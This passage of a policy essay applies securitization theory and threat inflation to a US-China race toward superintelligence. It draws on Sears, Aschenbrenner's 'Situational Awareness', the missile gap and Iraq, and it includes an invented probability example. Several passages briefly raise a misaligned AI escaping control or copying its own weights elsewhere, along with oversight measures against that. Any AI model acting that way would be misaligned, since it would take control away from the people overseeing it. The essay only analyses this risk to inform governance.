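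Neither government had waited for the result of the vote. The American navy held two atomic tests at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, and on 1 August Truman signed a law that barred the United States from sharing atomic secrets, even with Britain. Joseph Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945. The first Soviet reactor started up five days before the vote, and the first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949.

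Sears's explanation fits these events well. The Second World War had upset the distribution of power, scientists who favoured international control had less influence in Washington than officials who wanted to keep the monopoly, and Truman and Stalin each distrusted the other's intentions. But all three conditions favoured failure at once, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered most.

The failure of the talks also has a simpler explanation, since even two governments that feared nuclear war more than they feared each other would have had to agree on who gave up what first. Stalin gave his order before any American offer, which suggests he would have rejected even a more generous one. Acheson and Lilienthal opposed Baruch's attack on the veto because they expected it to guarantee a Soviet refusal. Baruch insisted on it anyway, which is better evidence for Sears's argument than the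 failure itself.

The timing of the proposals may also have mattered. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) treats the atomic bomb as a warning about how states adopt a dangerous technology and then cannot give it up. By 1946 one side already had the weapon. Nobody has yet built superintelligence, so an agreement on it would not have to begin with one side disarming. It would still face the advisers' problem with inspection, since the same chips and data centres can train a medical model or a military one.

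### How well the ten cases support Sears

Some of the ten cases overlap, since four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. Sears studied only three in detail: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014. The atomic energy case was a failure, the Biological Weapons Convention was a partial success, and the AI case is still ongoing.

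Other cases might have led to a different conclusion. Haydn Belfield, a colleague in existential risk studies, asks in *Nathan Sears* (2023) why the list leaves out the control of anti-ballistic missiles, an example of agreement between great powers. *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability* (2024) mentions further agreements from the nuclear age, including test bans, bans on nuclear weapons in Antarctica, on the seabed and in orbit, and the Soviet-American talks on limiting strategic arms. Rivals negotiated most of these because they served both countries' national security, so a state can accept limits without putting humanity first.

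The test ban of 1963 is especially relevant to self-inflicted risk because each government's tests were spreading radioactive material over its own citizens. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini exploded with about two and a half times the expected force, and its fallout reached inhabited islands, American servicemen and a Japanese fishing boat. Public alarm about this kind of harm, which involved no hostile act, helped bring about a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Rivalry may have delayed the agreement but did not prevent it. Both sides went on testing underground, where fallout was a smaller problem and cheating was harder to detect.

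Judging success is also difficult. Belfield doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention counts as a success, because the Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. This is a serious objection under Sears's own definition, which requires states to reduce or neutralise the danger. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* argues that conventions matter even when states violate them. Hardly any government now admits to having biological weapons, and scientists cannot openly work on them. The convention probably made such weapons rarer without removing the danger from the Soviet programme, which fell partly on the Soviet Union's own people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 of them.

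The explanation can also become circular. If a researcher infers that the national account prevailed from the fact that states did too little, then national securitization will accompany failure by definition. To avoid this, the researcher must identify the dominant account from speeches and internal records before looking at the outcome.

Cost is the most serious alternative to great-power rivalry as an explanation. In 1987, during the Cold War, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. Their efforts on global warming achieved little in the 1990s, even though the Soviet Union had collapsed and great-power rivalry was weaker than it had been for decades. If rivalry alone explained these outcomes, the efforts on global warming should have been the more successful ones. The difference is easier to explain by cost, since a small number of firms made ozone-destroying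 chemicals, while a much larger number of people depend on fossil fuels.

Verifiability alone cannot explain why governments accept some arms control agreements and reject others. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention even though it had no inspection system, while the lack of trusted inspection helped to defeat plans for atomic control. They probably thought a cheat would gain a decisive advantage from secret atomic bombs but not from secret germ weapons.

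Scholars have also proposed less material explanations. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that nuclear powers' need for a stable sense of who they are discourages them from disarming. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, criticize existing accounts of failure as scattered and improvised, and instead examine how warnings of extinction imply that humanity's time may run out.

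Sears's work supports the view that rivalry makes shared restraint harder, most clearly when a technology promises military advantage. It gives weaker support to the claim that emergency framings lead states to neglect self-inflicted risk. Most of the nuclear and biological dangers on his list require somebody to attack, and the environmental ones did not come from emergency programmes. A state could also fail to cooperate on every danger listed and still monitor its own laboratories carefully.

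### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman systems, published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that AI systems would soon be able to do AI research, and that millions of copies working together could produce superintelligence within a few years. He thought whoever controlled it would gain a military advantage that even nuclear deterrence might not withstand. He concluded that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win", and expected the American government to take over the effort in what he called "The Project".

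Aschenbrenner also devoted a chapter to alignment, the work of preventing misalignment. Current training relies on people rating a system's answers, and he argued that this will stop working once the answers are too complicated for people to judge. He considered the problem solvable but unsolved, and warned that failure during a rapid intelligence explosion could be catastrophic. His proposals included using AI systems to help supervise others, looking inside models for signs of deception, and assigning automated researchers to alignment. He also wanted defences in case alignment failed, such as isolating the computers that run the systems.

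He therefore addressed self-inflicted risk in his essay, and used it as an argument for getting ahead. If the United States is only one or two months ahead of China, any pause for safety could make it lose the race. A lead of one or two years would leave what he called "a reasonable margin to get safety right". He suggested, for example, spending an extra six months on alignment research during the intelligence explosion. The lead would also give officials time to direct the systems towards defensive work and deal with any new weapons of mass destruction.

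Aschenbrenner rejected a treaty as an alternative because he thought it would be unstable. A government that understood superintelligence well enough to fear it would also understand what it could gain by breaking the agreement, and would suspect other governments of reasoning the same way. He denied that he simply wanted American values to triumph. He wrote that he believed in freedom and democracy because he did not know which values were right and he wanted different ones to flourish.

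### The critique based on Sears

That summer, a critic who used Sears's work replied on an internet forum that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the dangerous race he claimed to describe. Once officials believe that national survival depends on superintelligence, they will find it hard to consider a pause or a joint international project, and will make decisions in secret, where safety researchers have less influence. Aschenbrenner's talk of the "free world" does not avoid this problem, because it resembles the inclusive ideologies of the Cold War, which in practice served national rivalry.

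Some of the critic's evidence came from counting words. "National security" appears 31 times in the essay and "humanity" six times. Of the seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger that AI poses to humanity. These counts are weak evidence, like the code counts in the American study, because a writer can discuss loss of control for a whole chapter without using either "humanity" or "existential". The passages about what the United States should do with a lead are better evidence of Aschenbrenner's priorities, and they show that he was willing to use part of that lead for safety.

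One reader replied that the critic had treated the choice as one between narratives and had neglected incentives. If each government would gain enormously by breaking a treaty, describing AI as a threat to humanity will not make the treaty stable. The reader also pointed out that Aschenbrenner had discussed a treaty, and the critic admitted missing the passage. Finally, the reader argued that the critic had to show that national securitization is riskier than an attempt at cooperation that might collapse, not only that it is risky.

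The critic answered that an unstable treaty would not make a national race the only option. Governments could still choose ordinary politics or risk logic, or treat AI as a danger to humanity without signing a comprehensive agreement. This is a fair reply to the claim that securitization is inevitable. But a government that believes its rival is months from a decisive weapon is unlikely to settle for ordinary regulation. The critic's appeal to history also depends on Sears's small and disputed set of cases.

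Another reader suggested that the main disagreement may be over how hard alignment is. Aschenbrenner thought that, given a sufficient lead, a concentrated effort lasting months could solve it. A lead of one or two years will seem of little value to someone who expects alignment to take decades, while those who expect it to be easy will worry more about who wins.

Even on Aschenbrenner's assumptions, several things have to go right before a lead produces safety:

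- The leader has to know how far ahead it is. An intelligence agency that overestimates the rival will report a close race when none exists.
- The effort to gain the lead must not provoke the rival into closing it, whether by spending more or by stealing the results.
- The leader's tests have to reveal the fault while there is still time to correct it.
- Someone has to be willing and able to stop the work.

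The Manhattan Project shows that a programme can outlast the threat that justified it. Its founders feared a German bomb. By late 1944 Allied investigators had strong evidence that Germany was nowhere near one, yet work on the American bomb continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost alone in leaving on grounds of conscience. The comparison with AI has limits, because the war with Japan was still going on and the project's leaders did not think the bomb might escape their control. Still, a government that wanted to use its lead for safety would be wise to fix the terms of a pause before the race began, since Aschenbrenner's six-month figure is an illustration and does not commit any government to a pause.

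### Measures that serve the nation and humanity

Some measures protect both the nation and humanity. The clearest example in AI is guarding model weights, the numbers a system learns during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the system and remove its safeguards. Guarding them denies a rival the results of expensive work and keeps people who might use a dangerous model carelessly from getting it. Some of the same controls could also hinder a misaligned system that tried to copy its own weights elsewhere.

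The critic of Aschenbrenner was less sure about this. If a rival can steal the results, racing brings less advantage, so poor security might make a pause more attractive. Relying on that is a considerable gamble, because a government might race anyway and have its model stolen.

Protecting the nation and protecting humanity also overlap in biosecurity. Because epidemics cross borders, a company that prevents its model from helping someone build a dangerous pathogen protects people in every country, as does a laboratory that checks orders for synthetic DNA. These safeguards mainly address misuse, but they show that a security agency can benefit people in other countries while doing its ordinary job.

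On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. He said that the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. This is strong evidence against any claim that rivalry *always* leads states to neglect self-inflicted risk, because a government in the middle of the Cold War acknowledged a danger from its own weapons and stopped an existing programme.

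National interest made it easier for Nixon to give up biological weapons. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its military planners doubted that germs would be reliable in battle. Biological weapons are also cheap, so wider acceptance of them would have helped weaker states threaten American cities. An AI system that promised decisive military superiority would be much harder to give up, because stopping it might mean losing the advantage the programme was meant to gain.

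Governments could better serve both aims by choosing carefully what to treat as a security matter. Another opponent of an American race for dominance suggests concentrating on specific dangers, such as releasing very capable models without restriction or connecting them to weapons, and leaving other AI progress to ordinary economic policy. Officials could then restrict the riskiest work without describing every Chinese advance as a threat to national survival.

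### Who acts in humanity's name

In 2020 Sears proposed a policy framework called "existential security", which would put the survival of humankind first. He thought a national security approach could make threats to humanity worse. Hobson and Corry welcomed the attempt to think clearly about the subject but feared the framework would apply the habits of national security on a planetary scale. Those habits include emergency powers and the division of people into "us" and "them".

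Hobson and Corry also question whether anyone can speak for humanity without favouring particular interests. Describing humanity as one endangered species hides the fact that some countries create much more of the danger than others, and that some people are much more exposed to it. Whoever defines what threatens humanity also gains influence over how everyone must respond. Hobson and Corry warn that the result could be "the practices of a global security elite" operating within existing international hierarchies. Sears came to share some of this concern. Belfield quotes him admitting that his own work was "guilty of papering-over difference" in its effort to create a common humanity.

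The war on terror gives their warning some support. Vuori observes that a universal cause can give a local dispute global importance and hide whose interests it serves. After 2001 the United States used the cause to recruit partners for its own policies, and China presented its campaign against Uyghur separatists as part of the same struggle.

The problem is hard to avoid under Sears's theory, in which the great powers play the decisive role in protecting humankind. If the United States and China agreed to stop all other countries from training the most capable AI systems, fewer programmes could go wrong, which would benefit everyone. But the two largest programmes would continue under the governments with the most to gain from them, and those governments could dismiss foreign complaints as obstacles to human survival.

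Hobson and Corry's objection is therefore a reason to look at whom an agreement restrains. Under the 1946 American plan, the United States would eventually have handed its atomic plants to an international authority. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of their civilian nuclear material, but lets the five recognised nuclear powers decide which of their plants inspectors may visit.

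## How exaggerating a rival's threat changes the choice

A government that races because it fears a rival needs an accurate estimate of that rival. If officials overrate the rival's programme, they may choose a crash programme of their own even after correctly assessing its dangers. The mistake is in their estimate of the rival, so more attention to safety would not correct it, though to an outsider the choice looks like neglect of self-inflicted risk.

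### What counts as exaggeration

Threat inflation means presenting a threat as larger, likelier or more urgent than the available evidence warrants. Whether a warning was inflated depends on what people could have known at the time. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain has not exaggerated if the day stays dry, and a warning made without evidence is inflated even if it comes true. Military planners also have a legitimate reason to lean towards caution, since underestimating an enemy may do more harm than overestimating one.

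Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, offers four signs that separate inflation from ordinary caution:

- claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible
- worst-case claims on many questions that have little to do with one another
- a double standard that accepts alarming intelligence more easily than reassuring intelligence
- circular reasoning, such as inferring weapons from hostile intentions and hostile intentions from weapons

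The second sign rests on probability. If honest analysts were equally likely to exaggerate or understate the danger, the chance that ten unrelated errors would all exaggerate it would be about 1 in 1,000. The first sign is harder to apply to AI, because experts disagree so widely about superintelligence that few claims fall outside the range of their views.

Kaufmann finds all four signs in the American debate of 2002–03 about invading Iraq. In October 2002, for example, the intelligence agencies judged that Saddam Hussein was unlikely to attack the United States unprovoked with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while President George W. Bush and his officials described him as a madman whom nobody could deter. Kaufmann blames the officials and not the agencies, which is too generous to the agencies, because a presidential commission found in 2005 that they had been wrong about almost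 all of Iraq's weapons programmes. Officials who said Iraq had such weapons were repeating what the experts told them, but they went well beyond the experts when they said Saddam would use them against America. The baseline for judging exaggeration can therefore differ between claims in the same speech.

Kaufmann adds in a note that the administration also dismissed the risks of its own war. Officials promised a short, cheap occupation and a friendly democracy afterwards, and almost nobody challenged them. This resembles the neglect of self-inflicted risk, because the same people exaggerated an enemy's threat and discounted the dangers of their response. But Kaufmann reports that these officials had wanted to remove Saddam since early 2001, so their wish for the war could have produced both errors.

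### Why exaggeration succeeds

Many political scientists expected democracies to correct such errors through open debate, which they call the marketplace of ideas. Kaufmann proposes five reasons why debate failed to do so over Iraq. The administration changed the question from containing a regional aggressor to preventing a terrorist attack on America. It controlled the intelligence agencies, so it could publish the findings it liked and withhold the rest. The public trusted the White House over outside critics, however good the critics' evidence was. The press, independent experts and the opposition party did little to correct the record. Finally, the crisis after the September 2001 attacks may have made people less sceptical. Kaufmann considers the first four permanent features of American politics.

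The essays that Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer collected in 2009 offer four competing kinds of explanation for why threats are exaggerated. Realists start from the international balance of power. Others start from domestic politics, psychology, or the shared ideas and language that securitization theory also studies. The contributors reached no consensus about Iraq.

Domestic explanations for exaggerated threats emphasise organisations with a stake in the policy. In a chapter on threat inflation in American foreign policy, the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation that favours military restraint, argues that the benefits of an expansive policy go to a few groups while the costs are spread across the country. A contractor that may win a billion-dollar order has good reason to publicise a threat, but no single taxpayer gains much by disputing it.

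Other scholars dispute parts of Kaufmann's account. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) rejects executive power and public fear as the main reasons for the failure, and argues that opponents of the war were in the majority but fell silent in early 2002. In *Selling the Market Short?* (2005), Krebs and Kaufmann also offered competing explanations of the debate. It is therefore more certain that threat inflation succeeded than why it did. The dispute matters for self-inflicted risk because a government that wanted to hear about faults in its own AI systems would depend on experts, journalists and legislators, the same groups that failed to correct the claims about Iraq.

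### The missile gap

The "missile gap" of 1957–61 is unusually well measured because the American government later declassified its estimates, which can be compared with a later count. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Several weeks later it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) recounts that many Americans came to believe the Soviet Union had a dangerous and growing lead, and that this belief influenced the very close presidential election of 1960, which John F. Kennedy won.

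The earliest figure in the table below comes from a 1968 paper by Howard Stoertz, an officer of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The paper survives in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). The figures for 1960 come from the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1959), a declassified estimate the agencies completed in February 1960. The range for June 1961 comes from Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, and the figures for September 1961 come from the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Later histories usually give the final count as four, as does Military Wiki, a volunteer-written encyclopedia.

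| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs in about mid-1961 | Multiple of the later count |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 | 125 |
| February 1960, all agencies | 140–200 | 35–50 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 46 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | 13–25 |
| September 1961, most agencies | 10–25 | 3–6 |
| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | 13 |
| Later count | 4 | 1 |

The rows are not perfectly comparable because the figures for 1960 and September 1961 count missiles ready on launchers, while the figure of 500 was an estimate of what the Soviet Union *could* have. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), Stoertz recalled that the early numbers depended on whether the Soviet Union ran a crash programme. By February 1960, the agencies other than the Air Force saw no sign of one.

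Analysts knew a good deal about how the missile performed because they could monitor Soviet test flights. But in February 1961 Sherman Kent, who led the drafting of the estimates, wrote that the evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no number, but thought the missile was too important a threat to leave one out. The estimates therefore included a figure that the evidence could not support, and critics of the government then compared such figures with American plans.

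The analysts also reasoned that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not show that there was none. This was fair while they could see very little of Soviet territory. But a search that finds nothing should lower an estimate somewhat, and by more as it covers more ground. By September 1961 the agencies believed they had good coverage of over half the areas where Soviet forces were most likely to put ICBMs, and they cut their estimate sharply.

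Most of the official error looks like honest uncertainty. The agencies gave ranges, printed dissents and corrected themselves when better information arrived. But British analysts made more accurate estimates of Soviet ICBMs from much the same raw intelligence, so the agencies could have reached a lower figure at the time. The American Air Force, which had its own bombers and missiles to fund, kept its estimates well above those of the other agencies even after the new information arrived. Public claims went further. Military Wiki cites a 1959 article in which the columnist Joseph Alsop attributed a forecast of up to 1,500 Soviet missiles by 1963 to secret intelligence. Even the Air Force expected only 800 in the estimate of the following February.

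The Soviet government encouraged the mistake by boasting of a large ICBM force. The Soviet threat to Western Europe was itself real. In September 1961 the agencies confirmed that the Soviet Union had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of America's European allies. British analysts had done worse than the Americans on this question. Stoertz argues in his paper that the estimates contributed to the missile-gap crisis but did not cause it. He wrote the paper for the CIA's director to use with a new administration, so it is partly a defence of the agency.

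Kennedy learned the truth in his first year as president, but the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. In 1967 Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and his successor, admitted that with better information the country would not have needed such a large arsenal. Fear of a surprise missile attack had also led the Air Force to keep nuclear-armed bombers in the air. Two of them crashed, in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, and scattered plutonium. By then the Soviet Union had hundreds of ICBMs, so the exaggerations of 1960 can explain only part of this self-inflicted harm.

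### An invented example

In this example, which uses invented figures, a government must choose between a fast AI programme and a careful one. The fast programme carries a 10% chance that the rival causes a catastrophe, for instance by attacking with superior AI, and a 15% chance that the government's own system causes one by escaping control. The careful programme gives the rival more time, which raises the chance of a rival-caused catastrophe to 16%, but it lowers the chance of a self-inflicted one to 5%. At most one catastrophe can happen, so the chances can be added, and all the catastrophes are equally bad.

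| What officials count | Fast | Careful | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dangers, accurately | 10 + 15 = 25% | 16 + 5 = 21% | Careful |
| The rival only | 10% | 16% | Fast |
| Both dangers, with the rival figures doubled | 20 + 15 = 35% | 32 + 5 = 37% | Fast |

Officials who double the rival's threat reach the same decision as those who omit self-inflicted risk. The fast policy reduces rival danger by six points (from 16 to 10) but raises self-inflicted danger by ten (from 5 to 15). It therefore appears safer overall if officials exaggerate both rival figures by a factor of more than 10/6, or about 1.67. The 1960 estimate of Soviet missiles was wrong by a factor of at least 35, although a count of missiles does not translate directly into a chance of catastrophe.

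Smaller errors can change the choice when combined. Officials who overrate the rival's threat by 30% and underrate self-inflicted risk by 25% estimate the total risk at 24.25% for the fast policy and 24.55% for the careful one, so they choose the fast policy, although neither error alone would have changed the decision. If officials instead add ten percentage points to the rival's threat under both policies, the totals are 35% and 31%, and they still choose the careful policy. A warning about a rival favours speed only if speed would reduce the extra danger, and that claim needs its own evidence.

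The fast policy is right if the rival threat is more than 1.67 times as large as in the first figures. The same factor can also reflect values. An official who estimates both dangers accurately, but considers conquest by the rival twice as bad as losing control of AI, will also prefer the fast policy. Most people would probably consider losing control worse if it meant extinction. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 strategy paper in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that officials could come to accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind a rival seemed intolerable, and compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

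### If the rival would build an unsafe system anyway

Supporters of racing can object that the example treats loss of control as something the government can avoid by being careful. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that they commonly claim China would race whatever the United States did. If a rival will build an equally unsafe system anyway, humanity faces much of the danger even if the government doesn't race, and only the extra risk that racing causes should count against racing.

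This is the racers' best reply, and it can reverse the result. If the rival finishes first under the careful policy, and its system has a 6% chance of escaping control, the total risk under that policy rises from 21% to 27%, while the total under the fast policy stays at 25%. Racing now adds only four points to the danger of losing control, and it still reduces the danger of hostile action by six. The fast policy is safer whenever it would prevent more than four points of accident risk from the rival's system.

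The reply depends on that last condition. If the rival completes its unsafe system a few months later anyway, the six points belong in both columns, and the totals are 31% for the fast option and 27% for the careful one. The Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign policy research organisation, published an essay arguing that if American laboratories reached superintelligence, Chinese ones could probably follow closely. Two critics of the race idea argue in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that AI knowledge leaks so easily that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. If either argument is right, an American lead would have to be decisive almost at once to stop the rival from building its system.

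A government also has choices besides racing and waiting. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence, so a country that finds a way to prevent misalignment has reason to share it with them. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the example, sharing safety methods could reduce the 6% without a faster programme at home. But some safety methods might also make AI systems more useful, and a government would hesitate to share those.

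### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The reply is much weaker if China is not racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that it was not. They found no sign that the state was investing heavily in a Manhattan-type project and wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close. Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors returned to the subject in an April 2026 paper, *When the Chips Are Down*. One of them presents much of its argument in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

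The evidence in Transformer comes from Chinese plans and spending. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on using AI across industry. The government has not centralized the country's computing power, which a state-led effort on that scale would probably require. Chinese investment is also smaller. Zhipu AI, one of the leading Chinese developers, had raised around $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues added that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race were still missing.

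Some evidence points the other way. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 includes a commitment to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", although Transformer reads the wording as cautious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was beginning to talk about superintelligence. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Abiri opposes a race and uses the figure to show that leads do not last, but an American official could as easily read it as a sign that China is close behind.

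The sceptical sources are also less independent than they look. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote two of them, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work for part of their case. They limit their judgement to China's behaviour "in public", which leaves room for a secret programme. Such a programme would need so many advanced chips and so much electricity that it would be hard to hide, so the lack of visible preparations is stronger evidence than the lack of visible missile sites was in 1960. It is weaker evidence about private companies. The American contest is mainly between companies, and Chinese companies could pursue superintelligence without a national project. There is good evidence that Beijing had not begun a crash programme, but weaker evidence that no dangerous Chinese system would appear if the United States slowed down.

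### Who promotes the story of a race

According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race began with China's 2017 AI plan. Companies soon invoked these fears in policy debates. In 2018 Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on President Trump's AI plan, and Abiri quotes its warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

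Military contractors used the same argument to win work. Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company received a $249 million Defense Department contract in 2022. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the arms-race framing as a critical asset for American AI firms because it brings them government patronage.

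One episode fits the definition of threat inflation particularly well. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, and no such project has come to light. However, Altman may have believed what he said, and this account is secondhand, since Transformer got it from *The New Yorker*.

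A financial interest is a reason to check a claim, not to reject it. Some promoters of the race had no obvious contract to win, and some also feared loss of control, which is a self-inflicted risk. Transformer names Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, among the groups that shaped the Biden administration's policy of restricting China's access to chips. Transformer discloses that the foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is its main funder. In January 2025, Wang published a full-page newspaper appeal telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". The same year, he and his co-authors published a paper that warned about gambling on loss of control.

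Officials have also used the race story to support opposite policies. Biden's officials used it to justify keeping advanced chips from China. Under Trump, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that America would win if the world, including China, ran on American technology. Sriram Krishnan, another adviser, dismissed imminent AGI as a distraction, and he and Sacks were competing for markets more than for superintelligence.

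Like Aschenbrenner's critic, Rendall and colleagues fear that talk of a race could start one. Samm Sacks, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, heard a participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complain that Trump's plan for "global dominance" in AI made life harder for Chinese advocates of safety. One remark is weak evidence of an effect on Beijing's policy, but such an effect could reverse the choice in the example. In the third row, where the rival figures are twice as large, fast wins by only two points. If racing provoked the rival into a programme that added three points of danger, careful would win again.

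### States that underestimate real threats

Governments also react too little to dangers that turn out to be real. Randall Schweller, an American political scientist, called this "underbalancing" in his 2006 book *Unanswered Threats*. He argued that states respond slowly when their leaders disagree about the threat or distrust one another, when their societies are divided, or when their governments fear losing power if they demand sacrifices. One of his main cases is Britain and France's weak response to Nazi Germany in the 1930s. The Cato Institute's chapter is mostly about exaggeration, but it also acknowledges that reactions to new threats are often slow.

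Governments have also underestimated their rivals' weapons programmes. Western governments did not grasp the scale of the secret Soviet biological weapons programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who had worked in it, defected to Britain in 1989. American estimates of Soviet missiles were wrong in both directions. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that, after the supposed missile gap proved false, American officials spent much of the 1960s underestimating how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would build.

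In the invented example, both exaggerating and dismissing the rival's threat raise the chance of catastrophe. If the first figures are correct but officials double the rival's threat, they choose the fast option and face a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 21%. If the doubled figures are correct but officials dismiss them as alarmism, they choose the careful option and face a 37% chance instead of 35%. Exaggeration adds more risk with these numbers, but dismissal would add more if the rival's threat were larger.

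Schweller's conditions fit Washington fairly well, since its leaders disagree about AGI, China and chip sales. Rendall and colleagues note that the government conditionally allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to export its powerful H200 model to China. They take this as a sign that the United States is not consistently racing. A reader who considers the Chinese programme a mortal danger would call the same decision underbalancing.

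Policymakers can just as easily overlook self-inflicted risk because of division or disbelief. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction and so underestimate the danger of losing control of it. Such officials will neglect self-inflicted risk whether or not anyone has exaggerated the threat from China.

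## How threat and time pressure affect judgement

Fear and haste can change how people look for and weigh information, so an official with an accurate estimate of the rival's programme may still misjudge the dangers of a crash programme at home. Psychologists have described several processes that could have this effect, but most of the evidence comes from short experiments with students or volunteers, and some of the best-known findings have held up poorly when other researchers repeated the experiments.

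### Narrowed search

People under threat tend to choose an answer before they have considered all the options. In 1987 the psychologist Giora Keinan gave 101 undergraduates decision problems on a computer that tracked how they searched the possible answers. One group was threatened with electric shocks they believed they could control, another with shocks they did not believe they could control, and the rest worked without stress. Students in both threatened groups were more likely to answer before considering every option, and they searched less systematically. The way students searched was related to how often they answered correctly. Nobody had a time limit, so the threat alone narrowed the search.

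An official affected in this way might consider only two options, a fast AI programme or doing nothing. The options that reduce self-inflicted risk mostly lie in between, such as a fast programme with a rule for stopping, or a slower one with better protection against theft. Keinan and two colleagues reported a similar result in another experiment that year, but the design does not seem to have had a large independent replication.

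Stress may also affect which information people take into account. The Association for Psychological Science (2012) describes Mara Mather and Nichole Lighthall's review of experiments in which people held a hand in ice water for a few minutes or gave a speech. Afterwards, they paid more attention to positive information and learned less from negative feedback. By analogy, a stressed official would think more about winning the race than about the system escaping control.

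Time pressure can make people take risks more seriously. The consumer researcher Peter Wright found in 1974 that students who judged cars in a hurry considered fewer features but gave more weight to the unfavourable ones. If officials do the same, a hurried minister might take a warning about AI misalignment seriously, provided it was among the few points in the briefing.

### Threat rigidity in groups and organisations

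In 1981 Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton extended the idea of narrowed attention to groups and organisations. According to their threat-rigidity thesis, an organisation whose vital interests are threatened uses fewer sources of information, moves decisions up the hierarchy, and then falls back on the response it knows best. In Washington that response could well be a large, secret weapons project. An engineer's doubts would have to pass through more levels of management before reaching anyone who could act on them.

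*Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary on the workplace psychology website Psych Safety, highlights a part of the threat-rigidity thesis that later writers usually forget. The thesis predicts that a group will become more cohesive when it blames a threat on an outside source and expects to overcome it. Members then support their leaders and play down unwelcome views. If the group blames its own faults or expects to lose, the thesis predicts that cohesion will fall, dissent will appear and control will loosen.

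The threat-rigidity thesis is the closest match in the psychological literature to the claim that emergency framings lead governments to neglect self-inflicted risk. It implies that a government worried about Beijing would suppress doubts it would listen to if it were worried about its own laboratories. But Staw and his co-authors based the thesis on earlier research rather than new data, and most of their evidence about individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s. They also did not think rigidity was always harmful, since a familiar response may be the right one when circumstances have changed only a little. A race to build superhuman AI would be a much larger change.

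Later experiments on small groups partly support the thesis. In one, researchers gave 27 three-person teams a complex planning task and warned some teams that the oxygen level might fall, though it never did. The threatened teams discussed less, their leaders became more controlling, and members coordinated with and supported one another less. *Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental* reports three studies in which people who felt threatened rather than challenged by a disagreement held more rigidly to their first opinions. *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict* linked large increases in perceived threat to poorer problem solving in a simulated conflict between groups.

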